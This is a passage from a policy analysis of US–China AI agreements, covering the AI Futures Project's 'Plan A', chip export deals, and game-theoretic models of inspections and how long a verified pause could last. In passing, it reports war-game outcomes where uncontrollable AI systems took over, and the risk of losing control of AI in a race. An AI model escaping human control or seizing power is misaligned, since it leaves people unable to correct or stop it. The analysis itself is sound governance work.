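Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, so checks on American sites would cover most of the places where someone could train a frontier model. China would admit fewer inspectors and could see that the United States was accepting the heavier burden. That would answer some of the Chinese complaints about rules that Washington writes for others.

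The arrangement would do much less to ease American fears that China would cheat. McGuire and other critics already expect Beijing to break its promises, and they would object that the deal exposed American companies while leaving many Chinese sites unwatched. It might suit a period when China had too few chips to train a dangerous model. It would become riskier as Chinese factories made more chips, so the number of monitored Chinese sites would have to rise with the country's computing power.

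Access to older American models may also be worth little to China. If the American lead is eight months, an American model released a year ago is probably no better than today's best Chinese model, which its developer may have released for free. Washington would have to offer something newer to interest Beijing, and that would reduce the American lead. After a halt, though, a model could stay valuable for longer because neither country would be training a better one. Washington could make access conditional by running the models on American servers and cutting China off if it breached the agreement.

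Economic benefits are more flexible. Negotiators could pay them in installments and adjust the amount without giving China any new AI capability. But Congress, where many members want to restrict China, would have to approve the payments, and money might not persuade Chinese leaders who see AI as a matter of national security.

### Whether any division of the gains suits both capitals

Friedman's main objection applies to all of these designs. A shared danger does not settle which country stays ahead, who gets access to research, or who sets the limits. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, but those are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment enforced by inspectors. Better verification would not help, because each side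 would object to the terms even if it trusted the other to keep them.

An example with invented numbers shows when this objection is right. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, a verified tie at 60, losing at 20 and a global catastrophe at 0.

| What the governments believe about a race | Worth of racing to Washington | Worth of racing to Beijing | Total, against 120 for a deal |
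|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect Washington to win (70 percent to 25), with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe | 75 | 39 | 114 |
| Washington believes the same, but Beijing gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning and a 35 percent chance of losing | 75 | 67 | 142 |
| Each gives itself a 50 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of losing, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe | 54 | 54 | 108 |

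When both countries expect Washington to win the race, Washington rejects an even tie, as Friedman predicts. But both would do better with a deal worth 78 to Washington and 42 to Beijing than by racing. When each expects to win, together they want 142 from a deal worth only 120, so no division can satisfy both. The LessWrong critic describes a China with this confidence. When both see a high risk of catastrophe, each prefers an even tie to racing, although each still thinks it would probably win a race that ended safely.

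So Friedman is right about Plan A's terms if Washington expects to win safely, but other terms might still work. Kokotajlo is trying to find terms like 78 and 42 when he says he is willing to lock in a larger American compute advantage. The example assumes that negotiators can move value from one country to the other. This may be harder with military power than with money, because an advantage large enough to satisfy the Pentagon could also frighten Beijing.

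Kokotajlo thinks the United States may be less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. He gives American officials several reasons to accept one anyway: they could lose control of the AI, a president or chief executive who controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, and rivals who expected the United States to become all-powerful might start a war to prevent it. An official who rejected the first reason might still accept another. Each reason lowers the value of winning or raises the risk of catastrophe, so it could move Washington toward the last row of the table.

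Friedman adds that power is divided on the American side. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' property claims, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. The METR employee, who likes the plan, agrees that it would require the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets. China's government, by contrast, can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but Friedman thinks it is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. Plan A needs both governments to have both kinds of ability. It also needs the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chips or chipmaking tools and would want something in return.

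Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as managed access to declared civilian data centers, shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, and some conditional relief from export controls. These would put less of each country's power at stake, leaving fewer gains to fight over. But inspectors who saw only declared civilian sites could not assure either government that the other wasn't racing elsewhere, which is what the larger designs are meant to do.

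### The odds

Plan A is unlikely to happen, according to its authors. Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance at between 3 and 15 percent. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", a looser wording that may explain the difference. According to Lawfare's interviewer, Kokotajlo raised an estimate from 15 to 18 percent because of the Hugging Face break-in. He also points out that the Trump administration moved very quickly from opposing AI regulation to using export controls against Anthropic's models, so today's political limits may not last.

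Even if an agreement took effect, it might not last. Friedman reports the project's estimate of about a 48 percent chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, the period the scenario requires. Combined with the authors' odds that the plan happens at all, this implies a roughly 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt it and keep it largely intact for a decade. Alexander's historical examples are mixed. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

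The project has also tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of these began with the two countries already interested in something like Plan A, and on average they went much better than the others. This is modest evidence, since these games started after the hardest political step and the project that wrote the plan also ran them. Some still ended badly. In one, the countries restricted compute without opening their research and made little progress on safety for several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, and AI systems that nobody could control took over. In another, the safety problem was solved, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

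If a deal collapsed, the result could be worse than if there had never been one, because companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown and would have them all available if the race resumed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times faster. The plan addresses this risk by leaving each country able to destroy the other's new data centers. Tom Davidson of Forethought would instead let algorithms improve and hold back the chips, since new data centers take years to build. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

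Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the countries adopt Plan A, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That risk would cut the value of a deal in the table from 120 to 102. The two governments would then prefer to race in all three rows, including the one where they see a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo would still choose the deal, because he thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues. Governments would have to nearly share that belief before they accepted a plan this intrusive and risky.

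## Whether chip access can still buy Chinese agreement

The US can secure limits on Chinese AI by easing its chip controls only if Beijing wants American chips enough to accept those limits, as Mallaby's trade assumes. Events since 2024 partly test this assumption, because Washington has loosened its controls twice and the two governments have discussed AI at several meetings.

### The 2024 talks

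The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while Chinese diplomats, according to the Carnegie Endowment, wanted the chip controls lifted. The talks produced no agreement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington lifted no chip restrictions in return and added new ones about two weeks later.

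Chinese officials clearly linked AI talks to chips in Geneva. But they were asking Washington to repeal its chip restrictions, and a government can resent such restrictions without wanting to buy the chips. Beijing's reaction once Washington allowed some sales suggests that this difference matters to whether chip access can win China's agreement.

### What Washington asked for the chips

The first concession was the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Washington stopped its sale to China in April 2025, then agreed to license it as part of the June truce over rare earths. In August, Nvidia accepted an unusual license condition, promising the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Washington sought rare earths and money in these deals, and the published terms included nothing on AI safety. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from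 buying it.

The second concession was larger. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. The change followed US–China trade negotiations, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

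Under the January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews each application separately and sets security conditions. The 25 percent is a tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and the tariff applies when Nvidia brings them into the United States before sending them on to China.

These terms covered money, security and the choice of buyers. None of the reported terms required a Chinese company to test its models for dangerous abilities, keep their weights private or admit an inspector, and none bound the Chinese government.

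### Beijing's import limits

Chinese companies have received few H200s, mainly because their government has held the chips back. AsiaOne reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest to stay outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

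In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Reuters reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's refusal is better established than the number of chips it has refused. The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $21 billion. Earlier sales cannot explain much of the gap. *The last Trump-Xi AI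 talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US trade official said in July that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong. Some chips may have shipped after October 25, or other sellers may have supplied them.

Even so, Beijing seems to be turning down a great deal of computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a company with 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. In principle, 600,000 could finish it in five days.

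Beijing limits how many American chips Chinese companies can bring home. The companies could still use the chips abroad, but the November 2026 rule makes that harder too. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license once a data center, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centers already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

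### The AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up, according to Stan. The Chinese government announced that an AI dialogue would follow.

In September, officials from the two countries discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). This was a more natural setting for trading chips for safety than Geneva, because the consultations also dealt with commercial disputes. The Washington summit a few days later still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). US officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the two leaders met.

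ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published after the summit. Both texts promise the dialogue and the incident channel, but the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". An Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists trade results including lower tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of the trade truce and Chinese purchases of American coal, but no chip concession.

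On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

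Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" at Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent described the military understanding the next day. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which could leave room for autonomy in smaller ones. Bessent also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military AI or chips. Public evidence of the military understanding therefore comes mainly from Washington, and neither side has explained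 how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

According to the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November chip rule (BIS (2026)). Bessent's Treasury was therefore involved in both the AI talks and the chip controls, which would have made a trade between them easier to arrange, but neither government has announced one.

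| Period | US chip policy | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Controls stay in place | Geneva talks end without agreement |
| November–December 2024 | New controls | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| August 2025 | H20 licenses for 15 percent of revenue | None |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales for 25 percent | None |
| May 2026 | Not discussed, according to the US trade representative | Plan for an AI dialogue |
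| September 2026 | No chip concession in the reported results | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | New limits on chips used abroad | "Minimum guardrails" and a principle on military AI |

Neither chip sale came with an agreement on AI, and the governments reached two of their agreements while Washington was tightening its controls. Beijing evidently does not need a chip concession for every agreement. But it gave up little in the agreements it made. An incident channel is a small commitment, and both leaders may have wanted humans in charge of their weapons anyway. Beijing would give up much more by accepting a verified limit on training or a ban on publishing dangerous models, and the record does not show what it would want in return for either.

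### Whether the chips have lost their value

One explanation for Beijing's reluctance is that China no longer needs American chips very much. The Chatham House comment of April 2026 supports a version of this. It argues that chips are no longer a lasting "chokepoint", a single point at which Washington can hold back Chinese AI, and gives three reasons:

- Demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce, and smugglers reportedly move chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.
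- Developers can improve their models through better algorithms and designs, as DeepSeek did, without using much more computing power.
- Countries increasingly compete over how quickly they put AI to use, and smaller models that don't need the best chips can do much of that work.

Smuggling makes legal access less valuable, but buyers still pay high prices for chips they can't get legally. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (somewhat under $1 million) for a server with eight H200s. AsiaOne reports that this was about three times the price a year earlier.

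Better algorithms don't make chips worthless either, because a developer that learns to get twice as much from each chip also gets twice as much from an additional one. The Chatham House expert accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. Wider use of AI could even increase demand for chips, since running a model for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of them. Chinese chips may be good enough for much of this work, which would explain why Beijing reserves its H200 approvals for training.

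Chinese chipmakers are selling more. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued in August that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. But both governments restrict sales of Nvidia's chips, so even Chinese chipmakers' 41 percent market share is weak evidence of which chips Chinese developers would choose. McGuire's estimates that Huawei's chips are weaker and its output is small suggest that many would choose Nvidia's, as do their recent orders. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. At list price, those orders are worth over $35 billion, almost 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200-generation chips in its last reported quarter.

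Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that the chip is useful. If Chinese chips were just as good, Chinese companies would have little reason to import American ones, and Beijing would not need to stop them. It appears to be protecting Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need customers to improve. Chinese companies want the H200, but the government seems to value it less than the sales it would take from domestic chipmakers. The government's judgment matters more to a bargain than the companies' does, because only the government can sign an agreement on AI.

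American policy also makes the chips less attractive. The Chatham House expert calls it "inconsistent and mercurial", and Washington first blocked and then allowed both the H20 and the H200. A Chinese company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips and software could lose its supply the next time the policy changes. Mallaby's sweetener would appeal more to Beijing if Washington could promise not to withdraw it while China kept its side of the deal, though Congress could make that promise hard to keep.

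### Whether Beijing is waiting for something better

Beijing might also be refusing the H200 because it hopes for a better offer. Washington still restricts Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and servers containing them cost more than 20 million yuan each on the unofficial Chinese market, over three times as much as H200 servers. Part of that premium pays for the smugglers' risk, but it also reflects how much Chinese companies want the newer chips. If Beijing expects Washington to release them soon, it might not want to spend billions of dollars on the older ones.

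There is little evidence that China is holding out for better terms. A country doing so would normally say what it wanted, at least in private, but by the American account, chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit. Beijing complains about the controls and objects to new ones, but no public Chinese statement offers a limit on AI in return for Blackwell chips or chipmaking tools. Chinese officials could have made an offer in private, and both governments would have reasons to keep it secret.

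This explanation also groups chips with chipmaking tools, although Beijing would probably value them differently. If Beijing is limiting the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, it has even more reason to limit Blackwell chips, which would take more of their customers. Advanced lithography machines, by contrast, would help Chinese factories make better chips. If Beijing is pursuing self-reliance, it would therefore value the tools far more than any finished chip. It might still approve a limited number of Blackwell chips for training, as it has with the H200.

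Of the things Washington might offer, Beijing probably wants chipmaking tools most, but they would also do the most to end its dependence on American chips. Washington would need Dutch cooperation to supply the best of them. Extra Blackwell chips would be easier to offer, but Beijing might turn most of them away.

### Whether Washington ever offered a trade

The sales may also show nothing about whether China would accept a bargain, because Washington never proposed one. The published record fits this explanation best. In 2025 Washington sought revenue from Nvidia and rare earths from China, and the H200 rule added security conditions for buyers. American officials also kept chip controls out of their September 2026 proposal for an incident alert system.

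The H200 by itself now looks close to worthless as an incentive for China to accept a serious limit on AI. Beijing has declined to import the chip in bulk even though Washington asked for no limits on AI in return, so it is unlikely to accept inspectors, or stop its companies from publishing models, to get it. Negotiators could try to remove some of Beijing's objections, for example by letting Chinese engineers check the chips for backdoors or by guaranteeing supply for several years. But a guarantee would not help Huawei find customers.

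This conclusion doesn't apply to chipmaking tools, because Washington has not offered them. It may not apply to computing power rented abroad either. Chinese companies can use a data center in Malaysia without importing chips, and Beijing has told them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The November rule gives Washington more control over this access, so it could offer licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies. Such licenses would be more useful in a bargain than H200 sales if Beijing objects mainly to imports, but less useful if it wants Chinese companies to stop depending on American chips.

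The two sales may also have made a later trade harder. Once Washington has approved a shipment of chips in return for a share of the revenue, it can't ask for a safety promise in return for the same shipment. It could still attach conditions to future licenses, but Beijing might see them as new demands added to an existing deal. Its analysts already object to "conditional approval", and a safety condition that Washington added on its own would look much the same to them.

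### What would tell these explanations apart

The clearest test would be for Washington to offer a fixed number of Blackwell chips if China agreed to let outside experts observe safety tests on its strongest models before release. If Chinese negotiators argued about the number of chips or the details of the tests, chip access would still have some value in a bargain, and its absence from earlier deals would reflect what Washington had asked for. A request for lithography machines instead would support the view that they are waiting for something better. A flat refusal would be harder to interpret, since Beijing might not want the chips or might find any outside observer unacceptable. Washington could distinguish between these explanations by offering the same chips for an easier promise, such as detailed reports on AI incidents.

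The unofficial price of H200 servers could also provide evidence without an offer. If Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's, that price should fall even while Beijing keeps imports low. It tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that the replacement has not gone very far. A fall after Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong would be much weaker evidence, because the larger supply would lower the price regardless of Chinese production.

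Two deadlines early in 2027 may also help show how much China wants American chips. The trade truce expires in January, and what Chinese negotiators request for its renewal could show whether they care most about chips, tools or an end to new controls. The deadline for overseas data centers that already serve Chinese companies follows in February. If many of those companies lose access to American chips and Beijing responds by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong, that will show it needs American computing power more than its import limits suggest. If Beijing instead leaves the H200s there and sends the companies to Huawei, Washington will have even less reason to think it can get an AI agreement by offering chips.

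## How much undetected cheating a deal can survive

Inspectors will miss some breaches of any AI agreement, so each government has to decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. A side payment can raise a country's tolerance. A payment in chips can also make a breach more dangerous for the country that supplied them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A state compares what it gains from an agreement with what it expects to lose if its rival cheats and inspectors miss it. It accepts if

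(benefit + net payment − inspection cost) ÷ loss from a missed breach ≥ chance of a missed breach

The left side is the state's tolerance. For a state that makes the payment, the net payment is negative.

Suppose each government sees a 20 percent chance that the other will cheat. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the chance of a missed breach is 10 percent. Both countries value the agreement at 10. On the same scale, the burden of inspections is 2 for the United States and 4 for China. The harm from a missed breach would be 100 for the United States, because it has a lead to lose, and 50 for China. Stricter inspections that catch 70 percent of breaches would raise China's inspection burden to 8.

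| Terms | Chance of a missed breach | US tolerance | Chinese tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors catch half of breaches | 10% | (10 − 2) ÷ 100 = 8% | (10 − 4) ÷ 50 = 12% | US refuses |
| Inspectors catch 70 percent | 6% | 8% | (10 − 8) ÷ 50 = 4% | China refuses |
| The same, with a payment worth 3 to China that costs the US 1 | 6% | (10 − 1 − 2) ÷ 100 = 7% | (10 + 3 − 8) ÷ 50 = 10% | Both accept |
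| The same, but the payment is chips that raise the US loss to 130 | 6% | 7 ÷ 130 = 5.4% | 10% | US refuses |

The payment in the third row works because it is worth more to China than what the United States gives up to provide it. In the last row, the United States gives up no more by providing chips, but the chips would let China do more damage with a secret advance. The United States would still agree to provide them if they raised its loss from such an advance to 116, but not to 117.

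The chip deal could work with stricter inspections. If inspectors caught 74 percent of breaches, the chance of an undetected breach would fall to 5.2 percent and the United States would accept the deal. China would also accept if its inspection cost stayed below about 10. The United States could therefore still offer chips, but it would need stricter inspections in return than if it offered a concession that carried no military risk.

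The result also depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent chance of cheating. An official who shared McGuire's low opinion of Chinese promises might put that chance at 90 percent. Even with the harmless concession, that official would want inspectors to catch 92 percent of breaches.

### Payments that deter cheating

The table treats the chance of cheating as fixed, but how a country receives payment can change that chance. Suppose a secret advance is worth 6 to China if inspectors miss it and nothing if they catch it, and that they catch 70 percent of such advances.

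If the United States pays China 3 on signing, China keeps the 3 whether it complies or cheats, so the payment does not affect its choice. Because cheating adds 1.8 on average (30 percent of 6), China does better by cheating.

Now suppose the United States pays the 3 at the end of the year, and only if inspectors have found no breach. China gets 3 if it complies. If it cheats, it has a 30% chance of going undetected and getting 9, and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 2.7. China therefore does slightly better by complying.

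A conditional payment still needs good inspections. A payment of about 2.6 deters this cheater if inspectors catch 70 percent of breaches, but the payment must rise to 6 if they catch only half. A real cheater would also risk losing the agreement's other benefits, so a smaller payment might be enough.

Deterrence could even make the chip concession acceptable. If the threat of losing the chips convinced American officials that the chance of Chinese cheating was 15 percent instead of 20, the chance of a missed breach would be 4.5 percent, below the 5.4 percent the United States tolerates in the last row. But China can lose only chips it hasn't yet received, so the threat weakens with each delivery.

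### How long a pause can last

Inspectors also have to find a breach while there is time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) focuses on this problem. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind.

If the follower secretly resumes its research and the leader stays paused, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the ideas it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the gap narrows. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a steady pace,

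catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how much faster diffusion moves the follower than its own research does when the leader stops. Gan's full model matches the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up only if diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

The catch-up time is how long the leader has to respond, and it shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A program can therefore work twice as fast after a year. A secret advance that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74. A system that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later,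 even if neither country had broken the agreement in the meantime and the visible gap had not changed.

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other keeps waiting instead of responding in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors find the advance in time, the other country restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

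These payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and advancing subtracts 0.8. Each country's payoff from a mutual pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

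A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if inspectors find the advance in time and 3.2 if they don't. To deter cheating, monitoring must keep the expected payoff from cheating at or below 2.5, which requires at least a 32 percent chance of finding the advance in time. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings inspectors would make per month if a country were cheating. The minimum is 0.383 divided by the response window in months. A 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, and a six-month window requires twice as many.

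Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month (1.5 ÷ 27).

The minimum and the maximum are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

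At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 percent of secret advances would succeed if anyone attempted them. Gan's governments accept this because they know each other's payoffs and therefore expect no attempts. A government that was less sure of its rival would want more monitoring. To catch 70 percent of advances at the start of the pause, as in the worked example, inspectors would need to make 0.1 findings a month, nearly twice the rate Gan's countries are willing to support. Even at half the monitoring cost, the countries could sustain that catch rate for only about the first four months. If governments tolerated little undetected cheating, the pause would therefore end much sooner than Gan's main result suggests.

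### What lengthens or shortens the pause

Gan varies the assumptions to see which ones matter most. In each case, the agreement holds only while the follower needs more time to catch up than the middle column shows.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
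| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |

The 31.8-month figure reflects the planned 36-month pause. From 31.8 months on, the leader would restart on schedule before a secret advance could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

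In matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader and lets inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game. The payoff from cooperation then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. Verifying the safety work may raise the cost of monitoring, but the pause still lasts longer than in the main example if the increase is under 27 percent.

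In the main example, monitoring at the start of the pause uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. Supporters of Plan A expect the equipment to be much cheaper. In a summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. That is unlikely to be more than half of what avoiding a catastrophe would be worth to a government that feared one. But this equipment would monitor declared data centers, and searching for undeclared ones would cost extra. Gan also leaves out the damage to a country's security when inspectors learn its secrets.

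### Chips and safety research as payments

If a follower had as much compute as the leader, was six months behind and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's main monitoring cost, the two countries could not begin a pause, but they could at half that cost.

This suggests chips are a worse concession than safety research. Extra chips would speed up the follower's research and shorten the response window. Matched safety research would leave the window unchanged and make cooperation more valuable. Gan's model doesn't include side payments, so this is an inference from it.

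Adding a payment to Gan's equations gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the leader gives the follower something worth 0.3 that costs the leader 0.1, the same ratio as in the worked example:

- If the follower keeps the payment even when inspectors catch it cheating, the pause holds until about month 17. That is shorter than with no payment, because the payment deters nothing and leaves the leader less willing to pay for monitoring.
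- If the follower forfeits the payment when caught, the pause holds until about month 21.
- If the follower would forfeit the payment but it consists of chips that double the speed of its own research, the pause holds only until about month 10.

Doubling the speed would take roughly four times as much compute, so a smaller shipment would do less harm. The last figure also somewhat understates the harm from chips, because it uses Gan's case of a follower whose own research is stronger but who learns less from the leader. A follower that got the chips and kept learning as before would catch up even sooner.

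China may already be closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to the leader. That follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. The 1.7 percent figure is near McGuire's estimate of Chinese chip production, but Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies have access to about a tenth as much compute as American ones. By Gan's square-root rule, a tenth of the compute would support research at 32 percent of the leader's speed. Gan's cases closest to that speed, at 27 and 42 percent, hold until months 8 and 2.5. On those figures, Washington would have little time to spare in its response window.

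The case for safety research also depends on whether the follower can still use it after a breach. Gan assumes that the research makes only cooperation safer, and that after a breach the follower returns to its own, weaker program. But Chinese engineers who had learned a safety method from Americans would still know it. If shared methods cut the risks of a race and a secret advance by the same 32 percent, the catch-up time needed would rise to 12.6 months, which is longer than the follower takes even at the start. The pause could not begin, because racing would be less dangerous. Safer racing would still be good, but it would not help sustain a pause. The best safety work for that purpose would end with the agreement, such as a joint testing program that each country loses access to if it cheats.

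Some safety methods also make models more capable, which would shorten the window, as chips would. Chips would be less dangerous if China could use them only in inspected data centers, where a training run would be hard to hide.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and warns against reading the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. No data support the values that the two governments place on survival and control, and the pause can shorten whether they fear a catastrophe more or less. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, and since the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the leader's threat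 to restart it is believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists before the follower does, in month 39.6. The response window matters less if all that counts is who reaches that level first, and more if the follower could use a brief lead immediately, for example to attack the other country's networks.

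American cheating gets less attention in the main example. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as the leader adds chips, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement holds only until month 12.4. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask about this case because the United States has far more chips it could use to cheat.

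In the model, every finding is true and public, and the other country can act on it at once. Real evidence would be easier to dispute. The LessWrong critic who asked whether *AI 2040* is actually a deal contrasts an AI breach with a missile launch. During the Cold War, radar stations in places like Greenland and Siberia could show each side that the other had launched. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might instead be a divided expert panel's conclusion that one probably exists. Weeks of argument over the evidence would use up the time available to respond, as slow inspections do, and a false alarm could end an agreement that both countries had kept. Even *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, stops at the detection of a violation and leaves open what response would deter one.

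Gan's proof that the shrinking window must eventually close depends on the follower's research capacity growing during the pause. Negotiators could change this by also capping the number of chips, which would stop the window from shrinking in the model. This is an argument for Tom Davidson's proposal to hold back chips, though the cap would need its own inspectors.

### How far hidden chips could get

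Gan's follower cheats with its whole research program. A program that large would be hard to hide if inspectors were watching the country's main data centers, so a cheater might have to rely on chips that the inspectors had never found. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten the AI Futures Project's estimate for this kind of cheating, which is more than a decade for a hidden 1.5 percent of compute.

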